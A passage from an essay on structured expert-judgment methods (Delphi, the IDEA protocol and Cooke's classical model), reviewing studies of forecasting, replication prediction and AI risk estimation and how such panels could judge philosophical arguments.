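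Their review does less to answer Sackman's complaint about manufactured consensus, at least for a philosophy panel. Researchers could show that convergence was harmless in those studies by comparing the final answers with the truth, which a panel judging arguments can't do.

### Dropouts and the organiser's summary

A panel can also appear to converge when nobody changes their mind. Suppose eight of twelve philosophers score an argument 70 and four score it 30, for an average of about 57. If the pass mark is 60, the argument fails. Three of the low scorers then decide they are wasting their time and ignore the next questionnaire. The remaining nine keep their scores, which average about 66, so the argument passes.

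Dissenters have a reason to leave, since in each round they see again that they are in the minority and may have to defend their views again. The organiser should therefore report the first-round scores of everyone who left. If they scored the argument much like those who stayed, their departure probably did little harm.

The organiser's summary is a less visible source of error. The organiser has to choose which objections to include, their wording and their order. Reducing a page of careful reasoning to "one panelist had concerns about step three" more or less decides the outcome. If the organiser quotes a single vivid objection in full, its author gains something like the influence of the central person in Becker and colleagues' networks. Sending every comment verbatim limits the organiser's power, though on a large panel few people will read them all. A compromise is to let each expert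 approve the summary of their own reasons before it goes out, and to publish the full comments afterwards so that others can check the summary.

### A recent Delphi study of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger recent Delphi studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, including cyberattacks, job losses and AI systems pursuing their own goals. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79 percent) completed all of them.

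In the second and third rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's earlier ratings, other experts' anonymous comments, and summaries written by an AI system. The questionnaire came filled in with each expert's previous answers, which they could change or keep. This saved time, but an unchanged rating could come from an expert who had weighed the comments carefully or from one who had skipped them.

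At least some experts did read them. One objected that others were treating the users who prompt AI systems for toxic content as "clueless victims". Another dismissed an argument about who is to blame for biased models as hand-waving. Experts can evidently have a real dispute through Delphi, though a slow one.

Experts rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it on a five-point scale. The researchers defined consensus as at least 90 percent of ratings falling within one point of the median and more than 60 percent falling exactly on it. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50 percent.) They set no such threshold for severity, for which each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm and the researchers averaged the results.

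Experts reached consensus on 81 percent of the vulnerability items with a median of 5, or "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 percent of those with a median of 3. The definition of consensus may explain part of this gap. Because 5 is the top of the scale, a median of 5 means that more than half of the ratings must be 5, so the item automatically meets the supplement's version of the second condition and nearly meets the other version. A median of 3 doesn't require that many identical ratings. The first condition, however, favors items with a median of 3, because it allows ratings of 2, 3 and 4 for them but only 4 and 5 for items with a median of 5.

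Saeri and colleagues give no figure for how far the ratings moved between rounds, so readers of the article can't tell whether the experts agreed from the start or only after seeing the histograms. Others can check the public data, but a Delphi report should include this figure because it bears directly on Sackman's charge.

The study also included a question close to philosophy, about the welfare and rights of AI systems. The severity scale had no category for harm to an AI system, and experts disagreed about whether the question concerned harm to AI systems or to people. The researchers left these ratings out of their main figures and warned readers not to take the low scores to mean that the risk is unimportant. The comments revealed the confusion, but more rounds of rating could not resolve it. An organiser who expects this problem can use the first round to work on the wording and start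 collecting scores only when the experts agree about what they are scoring.

### Delphi on questions of value and concepts

Dalkey considered whether Delphi could be used for value judgments, such as how much weight a company should give to each of its objectives. He proposed three signs that a group is estimating something and not just expressing preferences. Individual answers should not be scattered arbitrarily, they should converge after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar results. The second sign is weak, because his own students' answers moved so strongly toward the median. The third is more useful because two panels that never see each other's feedback can't influence each other, although they can still agree because their members share a mistake.

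An organiser can also run a Delphi without aiming for agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round "policy Delphi" with 29 European AI experts that used the first round to find the issues on which they disagreed most. The experts rated proposals separately for feasibility, desirability and importance, and gave reasons. A philosophy panel could likewise rate an argument's premises separately from its logic, which would show whether two philosophers who gave it the same overall score agree on both.

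The closest precedent for a philosophical Delphi is a study that Peter Facione conducted for the American Philosophical Association and published in 1990 as *Critical Thinking*. Facione asked 46 experts, about half of them philosophers, what critical thinking is and how colleges might teach and assess it. Over six rounds, they agreed on a core of six skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation.

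Sixty-one percent of the panel held that critical thinking includes dispositions such as being inquisitive and fair-minded, while others thought the term referred only to skills. A minority also wanted to withhold the term from people who use these skills for unethical ends, but most of the panel rejected that.

Facione's study shows that philosophers will take part in a long Delphi and can reach substantial agreement on a conceptual question. But his panel had an easier task than judging whether an argument succeeds. Experts who need a shared definition for teaching can partly settle it by agreeing on how to use a word, but their agreement can't make an invalid argument valid. Panels judging AI-generated philosophy could more easily adopt the way Facione handled disagreement, which was to report the size and views of each camp instead of running more rounds until the minority gave in.

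## Private estimates before and after discussion: the IDEA protocol

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make a private judgment, discuss their differences with each other, and then make a second private judgment. In a Delphi study, by contrast, they exchange arguments through an organiser, one questionnaire at a time. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, Wintle and colleagues (2016) used the IDEA protocol to forecast geopolitical events. It did well compared with a simple average of forecasts and with a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen.

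### From investigation to aggregation

Each expert receives the questions, instructions and perhaps a little background material. They investigate alone, ask the organiser about any unclear wording, and send in a private estimate with their reasons. The organiser then shows the group everyone's estimates on one chart, without names, along with the group's average and the written reasons.

Next, a facilitator leads a discussion, in person or in writing, to find out why the estimates differ. Two experts may have read the question differently, or one may know something the other doesn't. The facilitator also asks the group to consider evidence against its own view. Afterwards each expert privately records a second estimate, and the organiser combines these estimates with a formula.

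The experts never have to agree. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, strongly advise against seeking consensus, because groups that seek it are prone to overconfidence and groupthink, and outsiders can't easily verify how they reached their answer. If eight philosophers finish with scores near 70 and four with scores near 30, the protocol has worked as intended, and the organiser should report both groups of scores.

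The protocol doesn't prescribe a formula for combining experts' estimates. Organisers often take a simple average, but they can also give more weight to experts who have done well on test questions, as in Cooke's classical model. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* describes the repliCATS project, which pre-registered several formulas for judging research findings. One takes account of features of the original study, such as its sample size.

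### Four questions for each estimate

To estimate a quantity, an expert answers four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, in percent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give their best guess after the two extremes so that they don't anchor on it when choosing the extremes. They also choose their own confidence level, although the organiser will convert all the ranges to a common level. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) explain in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that an earlier study found less overconfidence when experts chose the level themselves.

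To convert a range, the organiser stretches or shrinks each side of it in proportion to the confidence level:

new lowest value = best guess − (best guess − lowest value) × target level / stated confidence

new highest value = best guess + (highest value − best guess) × target level / stated confidence

Suppose an organiser asks two philosophers how many of 100 randomly chosen colleagues would accept a premise, a number that a survey could later check. The target level is 80 percent.

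| | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Range at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher A | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 17 to 57 |
| Philosopher B | 10 | 70 | 40 | 100% | 16 to 64 |

Philosopher A's range grows by a factor of 80/60, or 1.33. The distance from the best guess to the lowest value grows from 10 to about 13, and the distance to the highest value grows from 20 to about 27. Philosopher B's range shrinks to 0.8 of its original width. B's range was originally twice as wide as A's, but at the same confidence level it is only a fifth wider. If the organiser averages the two, the combined best guess is 35 and the range is 16 to 60.

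The conversion is rough. If A's uncertainty followed a bell curve, the range would have to grow by a factor of about 1.52, not 1.33. The formula can also produce impossible values, such as a negative number of philosophers, which the organiser must cut off at zero. In the experience of Hemming and colleagues, more careful methods make little difference to the charts or the discussion. They also tell experts to correct any converted range that doesn't match their beliefs.

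A greater problem for a philosophy panel is that the fourth question assumes a true value. A survey result has one, but the quality of an argument on a scale from 0 to 100 may not. IDEA's three-question version, used for the probability of a single event, leaves out the confidence level. Hanea and colleagues accept that the upper and lower bounds on such a probability may have no strict definition, and ask for them mainly to make people think harder about their best guess. A philosophy panel could use this version and define the range as the scores the expert considers defensible. The organiser could then compare how unsure the experts are, but could not test whether their ranges are too narrow.

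### The Great Barrier Reef study

Hemming and colleagues tested the full protocol on 14 future measurements of the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef and the number of days on which the water would be warmer than 28°C. In 2016, 76 participants, mostly with a background in ecology, sent in first estimates. The researchers randomly divided them into eight groups and gave each group a chart of its members' estimates. For ten days, participants emailed comments to a facilitator, who circulated them daily, so the discussion was not much more direct than in a Delphi study. Fifty-eight participants then completed the second round. The researchers could check the estimates for only 13 of the measurements, because the method for counting stranded turtles changed during the study.

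Some of the discussion corrected plain mistakes. One participant had predicted 60 starfish per two-minute survey, and changed this to 0.6 after looking at the data again. The true figure was 0.14. Another participant had misremembered where the reef was.

Most participants kept most of their answers. The typical participant changed their best guess on 3 of the 13 questions and their range on 7. Of the 44 who changed any best guesses, 36 became more accurate overall. The researchers measured accuracy with an error score on which lower is better:

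| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Median group average | 0.032 | 0.027 |

Averaging the first estimates reduced error more than discussion did for the median individual, and doing both reduced it most. But discussion had a small and uneven effect on the groups. When a group's average best guess changed, it moved closer to the truth only about 52 percent of the time, but six of the eight groups became more accurate overall.

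The groups' calibration also improved. The median group's 80 percent ranges contained the true value 69 percent of the time before discussion and 77 percent after, a difference of one question in thirteen. The ranges were no wider overall, so the groups did not improve simply by hedging.

Hemming and colleagues had no control group that made second estimates without feedback or discussion, so part of the improvement may have come from a second chance to think, as in some of the RAND experiments.

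They also asked whether they could have picked the best judges in advance. Participants' ratings of their own expertise and their years of experience were both almost unrelated to their accuracy. The 13 people whom colleagues had recommended as experts did not clearly outperform the 6 recommended as novices, though these groups are too small to settle much. No one had recommended the most accurate participants. Men's ranges contained the truth 61 percent of the time and women's 81 percent, yet when participants nominated experts, they named more than twice as many men as women.

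Nearly all the participants had relevant training, and the study compared them only with each other, so the result doesn't mean that knowledge of reefs is useless for predicting what will happen to them. It does suggest that the organiser of a philosophy panel shouldn't fill it with the most eminent specialists, or let them dominate the discussion, on the assumption that eminence tracks good judgment.

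Participants can also share an influence from outside the panel. On one question, while the groups were discussing how many of a set of southern reefs would show coral bleaching, the media reported severe bleaching. Many of the reports concerned the warmer northern reefs, but participants' estimates for the southern ones typically rose. Hemming and colleagues also suspected that participants had anchored on past data in the questionnaire. They recommend withholding background information until the discussion. The organiser of a philosophy panel might likewise withhold published criticisms of similar arguments until panellists have submitted their first-round judgments.

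### Does discussion make experts' errors more alike?

Hanea and colleagues used a larger set of forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants in groups of about ten answered 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. They discussed the questions mainly on a website, where they could share sources and rate their usefulness.

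Most participants' forecasts became more accurate after discussion. Those who commented more and shared and viewed more sources also tended to be more accurate. But this correlation doesn't show that discussion caused the improvement, because conscientious forecasters may both research more and forecast better. This study had no control group either.

Participants also gave narrower ranges after discussion, a sign of greater confidence, but Hanea and colleagues found little relationship between confidence and accuracy. Participants' confidence was not clearly related to how active they were in the discussion, so the researchers suspect that people became more confident from seeing others' estimates, not from debating them. This fits the Zurich experiment, in which students also became more confident after seeing other people's answers.

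To test whether discussion made the forecasters more dependent on one another, the team also calculated the average correlation between group members' answers, given the actual outcomes. This is close to the correlation between errors that determines a panel's effective number of experts. Hanea and colleagues report that dependence was effectively the same before and after discussion. In a companion paper, *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018) describe the loss of independence as "relatively modest" and say that greater group accuracy compensated for it.

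This is encouraging, because the second-round forecasts were no longer procedurally independent, yet discussion apparently did not make the forecasters' errors much more alike. However, a correlation can stay the same because it was already high, and forecasters who read the same newspapers may share many errors before they talk. The result also comes from forecasts of events, and Hanea and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether discussion works as well in groups whose members want status, as some philosophers do, or have reasons to guard information.

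### Predicting which research findings will replicate

Judging whether a published finding is reliable is more like judging an argument than forecasting starfish is. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) gave 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, 25 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. For each claim, the participants estimated the probability that a repetition of the original study had found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The repetitions had already been done by other researchers, so the answers were known.

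They worked in five groups of five at a two-day workshop in Rotterdam in 2019. For each claim, they had about 15 minutes to read and make a private estimate with reasons, then about 15 minutes to discuss the claim face to face before making a second estimate. The facilitators didn't know which claims had replicated, and they asked anyone confident they knew a claim's outcome to stay out of its discussion.

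The participants' average estimate was on the correct side of 50 percent for 21 of the 25 claims. This is comparable to the best earlier surveys and prediction markets, although those covered different sets of claims. After discussion, 254 of the 625 individual estimates became more accurate, 121 became less accurate and 250 stayed the same. Wintle and colleagues also calculated each person's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Before discussion, participants' scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251. Discussion lowered them by 0.03 on average, and 20 of the 25 participants improved.

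The Rotterdam participants who changed their estimates the most also improved the most, and they were the most accurate in the second round. But in Dalkey's experiments, the students who kept their answers tended to be more accurate. This may be because the Rotterdam participants could learn something useful from one another, while the students were mostly sharing guesses.

The participants' written reasons show some of what they learned. One participant lowered an estimate from 70 to 50 percent after realising in the discussion that the paper's reported statistics did not match its sample size, an error anyone can check. Another raised a lower bound because "other people in the group had more knowledge in this area than me" and had expressed confidence in the study's design. This second change is much closer to deference, though perhaps a reasonable kind. People who rated their own expertise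 lower tended to improve more after discussion, so listening to better-informed colleagues may have helped them.

Participants explained 84 percent of their first estimates of replicability but only 60 percent of their second ones, where reasons would have been most useful. When a second estimate has no explanation, a reader can see whether the participant changed their estimate but has much less evidence about why.

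### Estimating cyber risk from AI

IDEA takes a lot of work when the organiser needs many estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) studied how much AI could increase the damage from various kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part.

These nine experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers had split it into ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance that a given step of the attack succeeds. For each factor, the experts considered AI systems of five levels of ability, defined by the hardest task each system could solve on a standard test. That made 50 estimates per expert, each with a best guess, a range, a confidence level and reasons. Between the two rounds, the experts discussed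 their disagreements in an online workshop. The facilitators were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

Murray and colleagues say that the process takes weeks or months. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a single scenario takes up to a month of part-time work. Estimates about a particular AI system could be out of date by the time the experts finish. Tying the estimates to levels of ability rather than to named systems partly avoids this.

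The researchers left the remaining disagreements unresolved. They turned each expert's estimates into probability distributions and ran a simulation many times, choosing one expert at random for each run and using only that expert's estimates. Suppose three experts think AI will double the number of attackers and six think it will increase the number tenfold. The average is a factor of about seven, which none of them believes. In the simulation, about a third of the runs would use a factor near two and the rest a factor near ten, so both views would show in the result. Using one expert at a time also prevents the simulation from combining estimates that rest on different people's assumptions.

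The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure a third of the researchers' baseline for a world without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. Discussion and a second round are meant to catch such mistakes, but experts with 50 estimates to explain may not look closely at each one.

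No one can yet say how accurate the estimates were, and Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers to make decisions. We can learn more from the study about how much work IDEA takes than about how accurate it is. A philosophy panel that asked for separate judgments on ten steps of five arguments would take similar effort, so it should probably ask about fewer steps or fewer arguments.

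### Peer review as an IDEA exercise

Marcoci and colleagues propose changes to journal peer review, such as written reasons and anonymous judgments, that amount to running it as an IDEA exercise. Reviewers would all answer the same fixed questions and revise their answers after a discussion. The journal would combine the final answers mathematically, and the editor would still decide whether to publish.

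Editors wouldn't need many more reviewers. According to Marcoci and colleagues, most structured elicitations use three to seven experts, and a survey of 142 journals found an average of about 3.5 reviews per paper. They would like editors to look beyond well-known academics to people such as graduate students and researchers in government or industry. The editor would see each reviewer's conclusion and how well the reviewer's reasons stood up to questions from the others.

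The protocol would be hard to run in peer review. Reviewers in different time zones would have to find a time to talk, and two rounds might not be enough because authors usually revise and resubmit. Marcoci and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits for peer review are untested, and testing them would be hard because there is no agreed measure of a manuscript's quality. Researchers can check whether a panel correctly predicted that an experiment would replicate, but replicability is only part of what makes a paper good, and a philosophy paper has no experiment to repeat.

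### What the second round gives up

Second-round judgments are private but no longer independent, because panelists have discussed the argument. If one of twelve philosophers points out an equivocation and all twelve then reject the argument, one person found the flaw and the other eleven were persuaded. Their agreement may be excellent evidence against the argument, but it is different from twelve people finding the flaw separately.

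The organiser therefore has to keep both rounds, because they serve different purposes. The first shows how many experts reached a view on their own. The second is probably the better estimate, judging by the reef and replication studies, although neither study can show how much of the improvement came from discussion. If the organiser publishes only the second round, readers may count its agreement as independent support.

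Separate groups preserve some procedural independence even after discussion. If the organiser divides twelve philosophers into two groups of six that never communicate with each other, neither group's second-round judgments can influence the other's. If both groups identify the same equivocation, each has found it independently. This works only if nobody carries ideas between the groups. A facilitator who leads both discussions could easily do so, perhaps by asking the second group a pointed question about the step that troubled the first.

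A facilitator can influence a group's outcome by choosing whom to call on and which objections to pursue, or with a single remark, as the chair of one mock NIH panel apparently did. Wintle and colleagues gave facilitators a checklist and guidelines for drawing out a range of opinions, to limit this influence. Accuracy hardly differed between their five groups, so there is no sign that any facilitator badly misled a group. But those facilitators didn't know the right answers, so they couldn't steer anyone toward them. A philosopher leading a discussion about free will is likely to have an opinion on it. An outsider, like the superforecasters in the cyber study, has less of a stake but may not notice when two specialists are using the same word in different senses.

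Written reasons can also reveal who wrote them. A philosopher who has spent a career defending a particular distinction will probably use it when criticising an argument, and colleagues will recognise it. In a face-to-face discussion, everyone knows who is speaking. A written discussion under code names hides identities better, but it is slower and doesn't disguise a familiar line of thought. The facilitator could rewrite the reasons in neutral language, but this might lose the precision that made an objection convincing.

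Making the second estimate private removes the pressure to conform in public, but an expert who trusts a famous colleague more than their own reading of the argument can defer just as easily in private. Asking every expert for reasons again in the second round makes this deference easier for the organiser to detect, since an expert who has deferred may only be able to answer that a colleague knows the subject better.

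## Testing experts and weighting them: Cooke's classical model

In an IDEA exercise, the organiser usually gives every expert's final estimate the same weight. But some experts are much better judges than others, and the reef study suggested that neither experience nor reputation reveals which. In the classical model, the organiser tests the experts to find out. Roger Cooke developed the model at Delft University of Technology and named it "classical" because it resembles classical hypothesis testing in statistics. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels that used the model, on subjects including nuclear accidents, volcanoes and share prices.

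### Seed questions

The organiser asks the experts both the target questions, which the panel was set up to answer, and seed questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives three values, called the 5%, 50% (median) and 95% points. The expert thinks the true value has a 5 percent chance of being below the first, a 50 percent chance of being below the second and a 95 percent chance of being below the third. The range between the 5% and 95% points should therefore contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

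Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the example of a panel estimating what percentage of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. If the panel meets in November 2019, and the World Health Organization will publish the figures for 2015 to 2018 in December, those figures make ideal seeds because the organiser can see within a month how well each expert did.

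Seed questions should need the same kind of thinking as the target questions. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that experts answer them no better than other people, and that their scores don't predict how well they do in their own field. Questions from the field can also be poor seeds. One panel had to forecast the amount of debris in orbit, and the seed questions were about the numbers of tracked particles added in past years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers were erratic. Cooke and Goossens consider this choice of seeds unsuccessful.

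When nobody can find suitable seed questions, Cooke and Goossens advise organisers to do something less ambitious, such as a survey of expert opinion. That would rule out using the classical model for most philosophical questions, unless an organiser can find a substitute for known answers.

### Scoring an expert

An expert's three points divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into these intervals in the shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organiser counts where the true values of the N seed questions actually fell, which gives the observed shares s, and measures the mismatch:

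I = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p)

An empty interval contributes zero to the sum. I is zero if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they diverge. Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some mismatch by chance, so the organiser has to ask how much is too much. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent of each other, 2N·I approximately follows a standard statistical distribution, the chi-square with 3 degrees of freedom. So:

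calibration score = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N·I

A score near zero means that bad luck is an implausible explanation for the mismatch. Here are three experts who have answered ten seed questions:

| | Below 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% point | I | 2N·I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | | |
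| Expert A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.057 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |
| Expert C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.149 | 2.98 | 0.39 |

Expert A has the highest score possible on ten seeds. A perfect match is impossible because 5 percent of ten questions is half a question. Seven of the ten true values fell outside Expert B's ranges, when about one should have.

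Many experts do badly on this test. Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of about 320 experts scored above 0.05, the conventional threshold in statistics. All of the experts were established in their fields, so knowing a subject evidently doesn't ensure that someone knows how uncertain to be about it.

The calibration score does not measure how close an expert's median is to the truth, and it can even penalise an expert for being exactly right. Hanea and Nane compare two imaginary experts with the same results as A and C. The two experts gave identical answers except for four medians, which C got exactly right. The scoring rule counts an exact hit on the median as a value in the interval below it, so C's hits made the shares lopsided and lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.39. An expert who got nine of ten medians exactly right could score as low as 0.003.

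An expert can also do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, which are of little use to anyone. The model therefore includes an information score, which rewards experts for concentrating their probability. For each question, the organiser takes the smallest range that contains every expert's answers and the true value, if known, and extends it by 10 percent at each end. (For percentages, the range can simply be 0 to 100.) Let r be the share of this range that each of the expert's four intervals covers. Then:

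information score for one question = sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p/r)

The expert's overall information score is the average over the seeds. For a percentage, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 has r = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) and scores 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60 has r = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) and scores 1.15. A wider range does not always lower the score. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, because that expert puts 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17.

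### From scores to weights

The organiser sets a cut-off for calibration and gives each expert a weight:

weight = calibration score × information score, if the calibration score reaches the cut-off

weight = 0, if it does not

Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose A gives wide ranges and has an information score of 0.55, while B and C give narrower ranges and each score 1.15.

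| | Calibration | Information | Product | Share, A and B only | Share, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 99.98% | 50% |
| Expert B | 0.0001 | 1.15 | 0.0001 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Expert C | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | | 50% |

B's ranges are twice as informative as A's, but this makes almost no difference to their weights, because calibration scores vary by factors of thousands and information scores by a factor of about three. An overconfident expert therefore can't gain influence by giving narrow ranges. Between A and C, who are both reasonably well calibrated, the information score matters more and evens out their weights. Any cut-off between 0.0001 and 0.39 would remove B.

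Each possible cut-off produces a different weighted panel. The organiser scores each panel on the seeds as if it were a single expert, then chooses the cut-off whose panel has the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke proved that with a cut-off, experts who answer many questions maximise their expected weight only by stating what they really believe. In a common variant, called item weights, the organiser uses each expert's information score on the particular question instead of their average score, so experts who give a wide range because they know little about a question lose influence on that question only.

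To combine the answers, the organiser turns each expert's three points into a probability distribution and takes the weighted average of the distributions. Organisers of IDEA exercises often average the points instead, which is simpler but can badly misrepresent the experts' views. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, imagine one expert with a range of 0 to 1 and another with a range of 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both views. Choosing one expert at random for each simulation run had the same effect in the cyber risk study.

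In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, which Colson and Cooke describe, two of the nine experts received all the weight, 65 and 35 percent. The experts had answered 13 seed questions about things like commercial fish catches in 2006, and 41 target questions about what such figures would have been if ships had never brought in foreign species. Their calibration scores ranged from less than one in a hundred million to 0.45. The panel's combined judgments had a calibration score of 0.93 with these weights and 0.04 with equal weights, and the ranges were on average 34 percent wider with equal weights. The median estimates of the damage were similar either way.

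Clients often object to giving seven of nine experts no weight. Cooke and Goossens answer that "zero weight does not mean zero value". They argue that other experts have already contributed what a zero-weight expert knows, and that including such experts shows how well the result would survive the loss of a panellist. Zero-weight experts also help set the range against which the organiser measures information. In a study of melting ice sheets that Hanea and Nane re-examined, removing one zero-weight expert cut the weighted panel's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. This influence is technical, though, and may not reassure an expert who holds an unusual but correct view of a target question.

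### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance-weighted panels almost always beat equally weighted ones on the seed questions. This is weak evidence for weighting, because the organiser chose the weights to do well on those same questions. Organisers rarely learn the answers to the target questions. One exception was a Dutch property study, where the actual rents became available a year later. On the seed and target questions combined, the performance-weighted panel had a calibration score of 0.33 and the equally weighted panel 0.06, although the equally weighted panel's medians were slightly closer to the truth.

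Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how Robert Clemen tested performance weights in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce at least that many wins about a fifth of the time. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not across a larger set of 40.

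Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80 percent chance of landing heads and another says 20 percent. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well, so each gets half the weight, and the panel's probability of heads is 50 percent. Now remove one tail. The remaining tosses favour the first expert, whose weight rises to 80 percent, and the panel gives tails a probability of only 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 percent. The test then scores the panel on the removed tail. The same happens in reverse when a head is removed, so the panel always gives the removed result a probability of 32 percent. Over all ten tosses, the combined probability is about a hundredth of what it would be with the original weights. The example is extreme, since neither expert deserves more weight than the other, but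 it shows that this test can make performance weights look harmful when they are not.

Colson and Cooke therefore removed larger groups of seed questions. For each of the 33 studies, they calculated weights from 80 percent of the seeds, tested them on the other 20 percent, and repeated this for every possible split, of which there are 45 when a study has ten seeds. Performance weights had a higher average score than equal weights in 26 of the studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. Their score was typically about 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times on the questions that had set the weights. The results varied a lot between studies. Performance weights scored more than seven times as high as equal weights in a study of flight crew errors, but less than half as high in one of surgical procedures.

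Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42. Their calibration on the new questions was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but they did better overall because their ranges were more informative. A client who wants a usable range may accept slightly worse calibration, but one who mainly fears surprises may not.

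The same team also tested whether differences between experts are due to luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the experts were equally good, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffled panels. By chance, this would happen in two or three studies. The team estimated that it would be a mistake to treat the experts as really different in about 22 percent of studies. So most panels seem to have better and worse judges, but an organiser can't assume that a particular panel does.

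Although the model does not reward accurate medians, Cooke and colleagues also checked whether it produces better forecasts. They compared four ways of getting a single forecast from a panel. Taking the error from a simple average of the experts' medians as 1, the typical errors were:

| | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the experts' medians | 1 | 0.70 |
| Median of the averaged distributions | 0.78 | 0.64 |

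They describe the best method as 58 percent closer to the truth, meaning that the simple average's error was 1.58 times as large. Part of that gain comes from averaging distributions instead of medians, which needs no seed questions. When distributions were averaged, performance weights reduced the typical error by about 18 percent compared with equal weights. They seem to have measured this on the same seed questions that set the weights, so the gain on new questions may be smaller. In an earlier analysis of 62 studies, cited by Colson and Cooke, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74 percent of 75 million predictions on questions that had not set the weights. Those predictions come from splitting the same seed questions in every possible way, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

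Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both of the main tests that support it. He and his colleagues have made much of the data public, so sceptics can run their own tests. The evidence suggests that performance weights are better than equal weights on average, for questions with measurable answers.

### Unstable scores

A method can work on average and still give unreliable weights on a particular panel. Cooke and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 study of ice sheets and sea level, in which 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Across the 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 questions for setting weights, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%. They conclude that cross-validation supports the weighting method but not any specific set of weights.

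The swings come from the calibration score, which a single question can change drastically. On the 13 questions of the reef study, the highest possible score was 0.93 and the best participant scored 0.53, a difference that Hemming, Hanea and colleagues attribute to one additional miss in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. Hanea and Nane warn that scores above about 0.05 should not be used for fine distinctions, and that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with ten seeds. They regard both A and C in the example above as well calibrated. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so if A and C had equally informative ranges, A would get more than twice C's weight.

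More seed questions would help. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, and Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a panel with up to 35 target questions and a day or more to work in. But Cooke and Goossens say that experts tire after two hours and that a session should last no more than half a day. Organisers can also report an equally weighted result alongside the performance-weighted one. If the two differ greatly, the client should know that the answer depends on a few seed questions.

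### When weighting is worth the effort

Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to the second-round estimates from their reef study. They converted the participants' ranges to a 90 percent level and treated the best guesses as medians. Only 23 of the 58 participants had calibration scores above 0.05. The researchers then combined the estimates within each of the eight groups in several ways:

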